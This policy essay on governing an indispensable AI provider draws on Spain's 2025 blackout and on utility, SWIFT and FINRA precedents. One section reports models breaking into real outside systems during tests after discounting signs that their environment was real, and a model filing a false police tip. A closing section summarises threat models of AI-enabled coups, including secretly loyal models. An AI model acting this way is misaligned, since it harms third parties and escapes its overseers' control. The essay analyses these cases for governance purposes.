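Red Eléctrica both runs Spain's electricity grid and owns its high-voltage lines. Its parent, Redeia, is a listed company whose largest shareholder is the Spanish state. Shareholders, rather than electricity customers, would therefore pay for a fine. The blackout of April 28, 2025, has tested whether that makes an operator easier to hold to account.

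At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, spent almost a year investigating. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the outage Europe's most severe in more than 20 years.

The problem was excessive voltage. Power plants and grid equipment control voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. As the voltage rose, plants disconnected to avoid damage, which raised it further. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 80 seconds, according to pv magazine's summary of the panel's findings.

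The panel found problems at both the grid operator and the power plants. The operator's staff switched important voltage equipment on and off by hand, which took time, and they could not see in real time how far plants were falling short of the reactive power needed. Several conventional plants supplied less than 75 percent of what the operator had asked for at critical moments. Many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level set for disconnection. ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout. The panel did not assign legal responsibility, as officials told the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament.

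Red Eléctrica (2025) had defended itself by saying that its daily calculations always assumed plants would meet their legal obligations. The Spanish government's report, however, identified planning failures and too little capacity to control voltage (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). The operator was right that plants broke the rules, but much of a grid operator's job is planning for other people's failures. Red Eléctrica's assumption resembles ERCOT's acceptance of winter declarations.

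Penalties have come slowly. Spain's competition and energy regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 cases against power plants in April 2026, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). More cases followed. CNMC (2026) cautioned that opening a case did not mean the company had caused the blackout, and said that cases could take up to 18 months. It expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 but is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

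The first fines the CNMC has prepared are for minor infringements, each limited to €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). Only three cases involve very serious charges, one of them against Redeia (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)). The oil company Repsol is suing Red Eléctrica and the distribution companies of three groups for €120 million, 200 times the limit on a minor fine, over damage to five industrial sites (Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026)).

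The regulator acted faster on pay, cutting Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for running the system in 2025 by 84 percent in November. It cited heavy use of gas plants to stabilize the grid and poor forecasts (Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026)). A regulator can cut a performance bonus without proving who caused a particular disaster. A nonprofit could tie its senior managers' pay to performance in the same way, which would be more effective than a fine that users end up paying.

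### Four ways an AI provider could cause harm

An AI provider could fail its users by going down, as a power grid can. It could also refuse service to someone who needs it, serve someone who misuses it, or run a model that does damage on its own. Different people control the causes of these failures, and each should answer for the ones they control.

| Failure | Example | Who should answer first | Who might share the cost |
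|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A hospital loses service for ten hours | The operator | The owner or cloud company, if its equipment failed |
| Harmful refusal | The operator wrongly suspends a hospital | The operator | A public authority, if it ordered the suspension |
| Misuse by a customer | A customer uses the model to break into a bank | The customer | The operator, if it skipped identity checks; the owner, if it had misdescribed the safeguards |
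| Harm by the model itself | A model breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack | The owner | The operator, if it ignored warnings |

For outages, an automatic payment would help more people than a right to sue. British electricity networks already make standard payments to customers after long power cuts. Total payments would need a limit, but that would weaken the operator's incentive to prevent failures. Suppose a backup system costing $2 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $500 million outage from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would be worth buying because it would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year. But if the operator's liability stopped at $50 million, the backup would save the operator only $500,000 a year in expected payments. The regulator would therefore have to require the backup and make the operator test it. Spain's regulator warned in October that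 nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power there (González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

If the operator had to pay for all misuse and nothing for wrongful refusals, it would turn away almost everyone. In the earlier example, access was worth $1 million to an applicant and misuse would cause $10 billion of damage. If the chance of misuse is 1 in 100,000, the expected damage is only $100,000, so the operator should grant access. But under this rule, granting access would cost the operator $100,000 on average, while refusing would cost it nothing. A better rule would hold the operator liable for misuse only if it failed to carry out its published checks, and would give a wrongly refused customer prompt access and some compensation.

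### Models that left their tests

Several models caused the fourth kind of harm on a small scale in 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

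Meta confirmed a similar failure, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed another, in which Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

Anthropic's incidents had two causes, a faulty connection and a reckless model, and either one alone would probably have been harmless. Under a grid-style arrangement, three organizations might be involved: the owner that trained the model, the operator that ran it and an outside evaluator that set up the test. The owner could blame the evaluator for the connection, the evaluator could blame the owner for the model, and the operator could say it only ran what the others asked for. Red Eléctrica and the power plants have had a similar argument since 2025. Splitting an AI provider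 this way would reduce its conflicts of interest but make such disputes more likely.

If a model breaks into a company's systems, the company should not have to wait for compensation until the dispute over fault is settled. The law could require the model's owner to compensate the victim first, then allow the owner to recover a share from anyone else at fault. International nuclear conventions take a similar approach, making the operator of a nuclear plant liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. If the damage was $30 million and a tribunal found an evaluator one-third responsible, the owner would pay the victim $30 million and recover $10 million from the evaluator.

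The owner is the best choice to answer for the operator's failures because it trained the model, earns money from it and can probably afford the bill. Many evaluators are small nonprofits, and unlimited liability would discourage them from running the difficult tests that reveal dangerous behavior. But an evaluator that never had to pay would have less reason to check its network connections. Its share of the liability could be capped at an amount that insurance would cover, and a regulator could bar it from further testing if it was repeatedly careless. The operator's main duty would be to keep tests off the internet unless someone had specifically approved the connection.

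Someone also has to notice the harm. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, a case covered by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a sensible response, but one that Anthropic decided on alone.

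A deadline for reporting incidents would not have helped much, because nobody had noticed the tip. The operator would also need to keep complete logs and search them for unexpected contact with outside systems. ENTSO-E's investigators could not explain some of the Iberian disconnections because plant owners had no fault records. If an AI company could not produce logs it was supposed to keep, a court could presume that the missing logs would have counted against the company.

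### Emergency powers that end on time

In an emergency, an AI operator would need to cut off customers with less urgent needs and take over chips that their owner was using to train new models. The operator should compensate the owner and could recover the cost from all users. If each chip rented for, say, $3 an hour, borrowing 20,000 of them for three days would cost $4.3 million.

The Texas price shows why such a power needs a clear end. The commission had tied the $9,000 price to the power cuts, but ERCOT kept it in place while it judged that the wider emergency was continuing. An AI operator's rules could end its emergency powers automatically once the operator had met, say, 95 percent of normal demand for an hour. If it still needed the chips, it would have to ask the regulator for more time and publish its reasons.

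A public authority might also order the operator to withdraw a dangerous model. The operator should not have to compensate customers for obeying promptly, or it might delay while its lawyers argued over the order. Anyone who thought the order unjustified could seek compensation from the authority.

### Keeping a failed provider running

A provider could also go bankrupt while its models still worked. In ordinary insolvency, the person in charge must raise as much money as possible for creditors, which might mean selling the chips and closing the service. Britain has a different procedure for some utilities and energy suppliers, called special administration. A court appoints an administrator whose main duty is to keep the service running until someone rescues or buys the company, and the government can lend money in the meantime. Bulb, an energy supplier with well over a million customers,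 entered special administration in November 2021, and Octopus Energy took over the business about a year later.

Administration could suit an AI provider well, because pausing the training of new models would save so much money. In the earlier example, a provider spent $10 billion a year answering a trillion queries and $5 billion on training. If it charged 1.2 cents per query, it would take in $12 billion and lose $3 billion. An administrator who paused training would turn that loss into a surplus of $2 billion a year, before any payments on old debts, and users would keep the model they relied on.

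The pause in training could not last long, because security teams would soon need a newer model and researchers with nothing to train would leave for other laboratories. The administrator would therefore have to find a buyer within months. If the only plausible buyer were another leading laboratory, the sale would leave users with even fewer alternatives, and the government might have to lend money to restart training while the administrator looked for another buyer.

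The administrator would also need the weights, the chips and enough engineers to run them. A custodian with a master copy would supply the weights. To keep the chips, the administrator would need a law that stops cloud companies from canceling their contracts because of the bankruptcy, as long as it keeps paying. Without such a law, it might have little time, since Anthropic's contract with xAI, for example, can be canceled on 90 days' notice.

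If the owner failed because its newest model was dangerous, keeping that model running would be a mistake. The administrator could return customers to the previous version if the operator had kept it working and tested switching back to it.

The independent operator could fail too, through fraud or incompetence. It would be easier to replace than the provider, because it would own little and its users would still need to pay its fees. The regulator could appoint new managers or transfer the staff and software to another body, much as the British government did when it bought National Grid's system operator.

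## Other ways to govern an indispensable provider

An independent operator would need a new law, a regulator, a monitor and a contract with an owner who would probably not want to sign it. A government could instead keep the provider intact and regulate it directly, buy it, transfer it to its users, or rely on an industry body under federal supervision.

| Arrangement | Who controls access | Who funds growth | Who can remove the managers | How fast rules change | Where power ends up |
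|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent operator | The operator's board, under a regulator | The owner's investors | The operator's board, for the operator only | About 60 days on the grid, or years if members have a veto | Split among owner, operator and regulator |
| Direct regulation | The provider, within the regulator's rules | The provider's investors | Shareholders | Months or years, with faster emergency orders | Mostly with the provider |
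| Public ownership | The government or its appointees | Taxpayers, customers and lenders | The government | As fast as the government wants | With the government |
| User ownership | A board that users elect | Users | Users, through the board | As fast as the largest users agree | With the largest users |
| Supervised industry body | Each provider, within common rules | Each provider's investors | Each provider's shareholders | Months, if the supervisor sets deadlines | With the providers |

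### Regulating the provider directly

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the nonprofit that wants AI designated as critical infrastructure, has also drafted a plan for direct regulation. The plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a single model. The government would set minimum safety standards, and a standing team would examine each developer, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

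Leaving the provider whole has advantages. The provider could keep moving chips between serving customers and training models as demand changed, and its engineers could fix a model and the product built on it together. After an accident, there would be no separate owner and operator to blame each other.

But the provider would still have a motive to favor its own products, and ARI's plan deals with safety rather than fair access. A government could add a neutrality rule like the one Ramzanali and Rajan drafted. The regulator would then have to police a company that profits from breaking the rule, as FERC struggled to do in the years after Order 888.

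Direct regulation also depends heavily on who controls the regulator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. This weakens any plan that relies on a regulator like FERC, including the independent operator. But the president could not dismiss a private nonprofit's board, so an operator would keep some protection that an agency has lost.

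Washington has already shown how informal its control can be. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Thomas, informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A customer who relied on either company's model would have had no hearing and no published rule to cite. ARI's 72-hour limit would be a big improvement.

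### Buying the provider

Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder step, having the government acquire shares in AI companies, according to *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026). Shares would give the public part of the profits, but a minority stake would not let the government decide who gets access.

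Full ownership would end the conflict between shareholders and customers, but it would cost far more than Britain's purchase of its electricity system operator. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Borrowing that much at 4 percent would cost the US government $56 billion a year in interest, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue. Paying far less than the market value would probably lead to years of litigation, because the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property.

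The government would then have to fund new models. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, shows why this can be difficult. It funds itself through power sales and borrowing, but Congress capped its debt at $30 billion in 1979 and has never raised the limit. A similar cap would cover only one of the $20 billion training runs in the earlier example.

A president can also easily disrupt the TVA's board. In spring 2025 President Trump dismissed two directors, which left the board without a quorum for months. An AI provider without a quorum could keep answering requests, but it might have nobody with the authority to approve a new data center or a disputed safety rule.

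### Giving it to the users

Banks own SWIFT, the network that carries their payment instructions. They founded it in 1973 as a Belgian cooperative, and it now connects more than 11,000 financial institutions. It allocates shares according to how much each member uses the network, and shareholders elect a board of 25. The six countries with the most shares can each propose two directors, the next ten can each propose one, and the remaining countries can together propose up to three. Central banks, led by Belgium's, oversee SWIFT.

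This works because SWIFT's owners mostly want cheap, reliable messaging from it. SWIFT doesn't lend money or take deposits, so it has no banking business of its own to favor. It also costs much less to run than an AI laboratory. If 1,000 large users had to fund a $20 billion training run, each would pay an average of $20 million for a model that might fail. Many would prefer to wait and buy access later. The provider could discourage this by charging outsiders more or refusing to serve them, but then it would no longer be open to everyone.

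User-owners can also shut out competitors. Visa and Mastercard used to belong to the banks that issued their cards, and both networks barred those banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. A federal court ruled in 2001 that this broke competition law. If an AI provider's user-owners included several big software companies, those companies could easily agree on terms that kept out a new competitor.

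User ownership also doesn't protect a provider from political pressure. In November 2018 SWIFT, a European company, cut off several Iranian banks after the United States threatened sanctions, even though the European Union opposed those sanctions. An AI provider with American chips and engineers would find it even harder to refuse the US government, whoever owned it.

### A self-regulator for AI

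The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit, funded by US brokers, that writes and enforces rules for them. It is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. In 2026, several influential people in Washington and the AI industry adopted this as their preferred model for regulating AI.

Thomas proposed an AI version in April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. AI companies would fund it, and a board of independent directors and industry representatives would run it. A federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would have the final veto. Google argued that such a body could pay enough to hire AI experts and keep up with the technology. At first, outside auditors would check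 each year whether a laboratory had followed its own safety procedures. Later the FARO would set common standards, and the auditors would also check whether laboratories met them.

The audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence, after the company had a chance to fix any problems. That would protect secrets and encourage repairs, but customers would learn much less from the audits than PJM's users learn from their market monitor.

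OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes building up an existing government body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal came out in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

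OpenAI's plan would leave the final decision on a release with the company that profits from it. Publishing CAISI's findings would put some pressure on the company, particularly if business customers refused to buy a model with a bad report, but customers of an indispensable provider could not refuse for long.

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on FINRA. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A reprint of the Bloomberg report, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input.

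### Who would sit on the board

Thomas worked out the details that most of these proposals left open. Independent members would have a majority of two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. New independent members would need the support of both the industry members and the sitting independent ones. Only the board could remove a member. The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single laboratory could threaten to withhold its share.

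The supervising agency could give the industry body a deadline to propose a rule and write its own if the proposal was inadequate. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, is the same kind of supervised industry body. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a given subject but, as Thomas explains, cannot punish a poor response. FERC and NERC had both recommended better winter preparation since 2011, but the first mandatory national standards on it took effect only in April 2023, two years after the Texas disaster. Thomas expects an industry body to write rules faster than a government agency would, but NERC's record suggests that this happens only under pressure.

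NERC writes standards for hundreds of companies across the continent, including PJM, but it does not dispatch power plants or decide who gets to use a transmission line. A FARO would likewise set and check standards for several AI companies without running any of them. It could require them all to test their models for hacking ability, but a startup that lost access to Claude would have nobody to appeal to unless the standards covered fair access.

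Such a body might also work less well if one provider became indispensable. Thomas expects laboratories to want their rivals closely scrutinized, which would encourage enforcement. That is plausible with three strong members, but if only one remained, it could dominate the industry's seats, and the smaller members might depend on it for models.

### Where federal action stands

Officials circulated a draft executive order for the White House's plan to create a self-regulatory organization, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

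On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including independent oversight by boards and checks by outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

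Critics disagreed about what should come next. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, drew the opposite lesson from finance, that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. They worried about different kinds of capture, and recent events partly supported both concerns.

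A FARO would need a competent supervisor, but the obvious candidate, the government's AI tester CAISI, was losing its independence by November. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

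As of early December, no federal law or order appears to have created a self-regulator for AI. The new Congress may try to create one in January. Schneier and Sanders cite an October survey in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, but the parties have not agreed on what kind.

### How good regulation can protect a monopoly

All of these arrangements, the independent operator included, face the same serious objection. Making a monopoly fair and safe may also make it permanent.

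The American telephone system shows how a regulator can end up protecting the monopoly it supervises. Regulators oversaw AT&T's prices for decades and accepted its rule against attaching other companies' equipment to its phones. In 1948 a small company complained that AT&T was blocking sales of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. The Federal Communications Commission took seven years to rule, and sided with AT&T. A court overturned that decision in 1956, but the commission did not open the network to other companies' devices more generally until 1968.

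An AI regulator could come to protect a provider for financial reasons as well. If it had promised that customers would pay for $100 billion of chips and models under the revenue formula, a cheaper rival would threaten that promise by drawing customers away. The regulator would then have to raise prices for those who stayed or let investors take the loss.

Fair access would also give customers less reason to keep a backup. Suppose a company would lose $30 million if its provider cut it off, and a contract with a second provider costs $1 million a year. If the chance of losing access is 5 percent a year, the expected annual loss is $1.5 million, and the second contract is worth buying. If an independent operator reduces the chance to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $300,000 and the company cancels the contract. This is sensible for each company, but if thousands do it, the second provider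 may go out of business.

The objection is weaker if the provider is already a natural monopoly, because there may be no second provider to lose. It is strongest in a market like that of December 2026, where three leaders are competing and a government might act too early. An expiry date would help. ARI's whole plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and an independent operator's mandate could end sooner unless the regulator again found the provider indispensable. OpenAI's framework is also meant to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

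### Keeping a second provider in business

A government could try to stop any provider from becoming indispensable. The cheapest way is probably interoperability, which lets customers move between models without rebuilding their products. Providers could accept requests in a common format and let customers take their stored history with them. This would let customers switch faster, but it would not give the remaining providers enough chips to serve everyone who switched at once.

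Competition authorities could also stop leading laboratories from buying each other or signing exclusive deals with cloud companies. Blocking a merger is far easier than breaking up a monopoly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025, nearly five years in which an AI laboratory might release a dozen models.

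Governments can also build alternatives. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Anyone can download it and no company can withdraw it, but even at release it was well behind the best commercial models. A public model like this could keep basic services running during an outage, though it would not replace the newest model for a security team.

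Paying a private company to stay in the market might work better. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, although one company would have been cheaper. Boeing's capsule had so many problems on its first crewed flight in 2024 that NASA brought the two astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule. Without the SpaceX contract, NASA would have had to rely on Russia.

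The same reasoning can justify the cost of a second AI laboratory, which added $5 billion a year in training costs in the earlier example. If losing the sole provider would do $200 billion of damage and had a 3 percent chance of happening each year, a backup that prevented all of the damage would be worth $6 billion a year. The backup would be worth much less if both laboratories rented the same data centers, since one fire or cyberattack could stop both.

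### Competition and safety

The usual objection to competition is that laboratories will cut corners. Suppose two laboratories could each spend two more months testing a new model. The testing would save each laboratory an expected $1 billion in accident costs and save the public a further $3 billion. If both wait, each loses $500 million. If only one waits, it loses $3 billion in sales to the other. A laboratory that expects its rival to release immediately will do the same, because waiting would lose it $3 billion and save it only $1 billion. A monopolist that lost only $500 million by waiting would do the testing without a rule requiring it.

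There is some evidence of this kind of pressure. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition with Anthropic and Google is a likely reason, but managers at monopolies ignore warnings too, and their customers can't switch to another provider afterwards.

A binding rule that made both laboratories test for two months would leave each $500 million better off than if both released immediately, and would also protect the public. Common safety standards are therefore more useful with several providers than with one, and a body like a FARO fits a competitive market better than a monopoly. But it has to be able to enforce its rules, because under a voluntary accord the laboratory that waits can still lose its $3 billion.

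A rule like this would also have to deal with foreign competitors. If Chinese laboratories are only months behind, an American monopolist could face almost as much pressure as two American rivals would.

### One project or several

Some people expect, or want, the most advanced AI development to end up in a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of one before the end of the decade. A single project could delay a dangerous model without losing ground to a domestic rival. It could also put its best security staff in one place, instead of relying on several companies to protect their model weights from spies.

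Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought questioned this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argued that a large government project might alarm China and make the international race worse, and would be a more attractive target for spies. They were unsure about the overall effect on security and racing, but leaned against a single project mainly because they thought it would clearly concentrate power.

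*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how bad that concentration could become. Seizing power today takes the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do most of their work, a few leaders might no longer need them. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them, and it could later spread through the government and army. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

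The argument depends on AI that can replace large numbers of skilled people, including some who carry weapons, and on nobody else having comparable systems. Both conditions are demanding, but an indispensable provider would be much closer to meeting the second than any company is now.

An independent operator would help most against exclusive access, as long as its rules covered the owner's internal use as well as use by customers. If executives could run an unreleased model on their own servers without telling anyone, the operator's published terms would not constrain them. The operator would offer less protection against a secret loyalty, because the owner could build it in during training, before the operator received the model. Finding it would take outside inspectors with access to the training process, and even they might miss it.

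Public ownership is the riskiest of the arrangements in this respect, because a head of government who already commanded the army would also control the dominant AI system. But a president could also take over an independent operator's board, or abuse its emergency powers, to cut off opponents while giving loyal agencies whatever they asked for. Requiring a court to approve separately any military or police use of the most capable models would make that harder.

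Several competing providers protect against a seizure of power better than any board does, because its opponents could defend themselves with another laboratory's models. Competition makes accidents more likely, but common standards can reduce that danger without putting everything under one owner. It is harder to think of a rule that would restrain whoever controlled the only system that mattered, since they might be able to ignore it.
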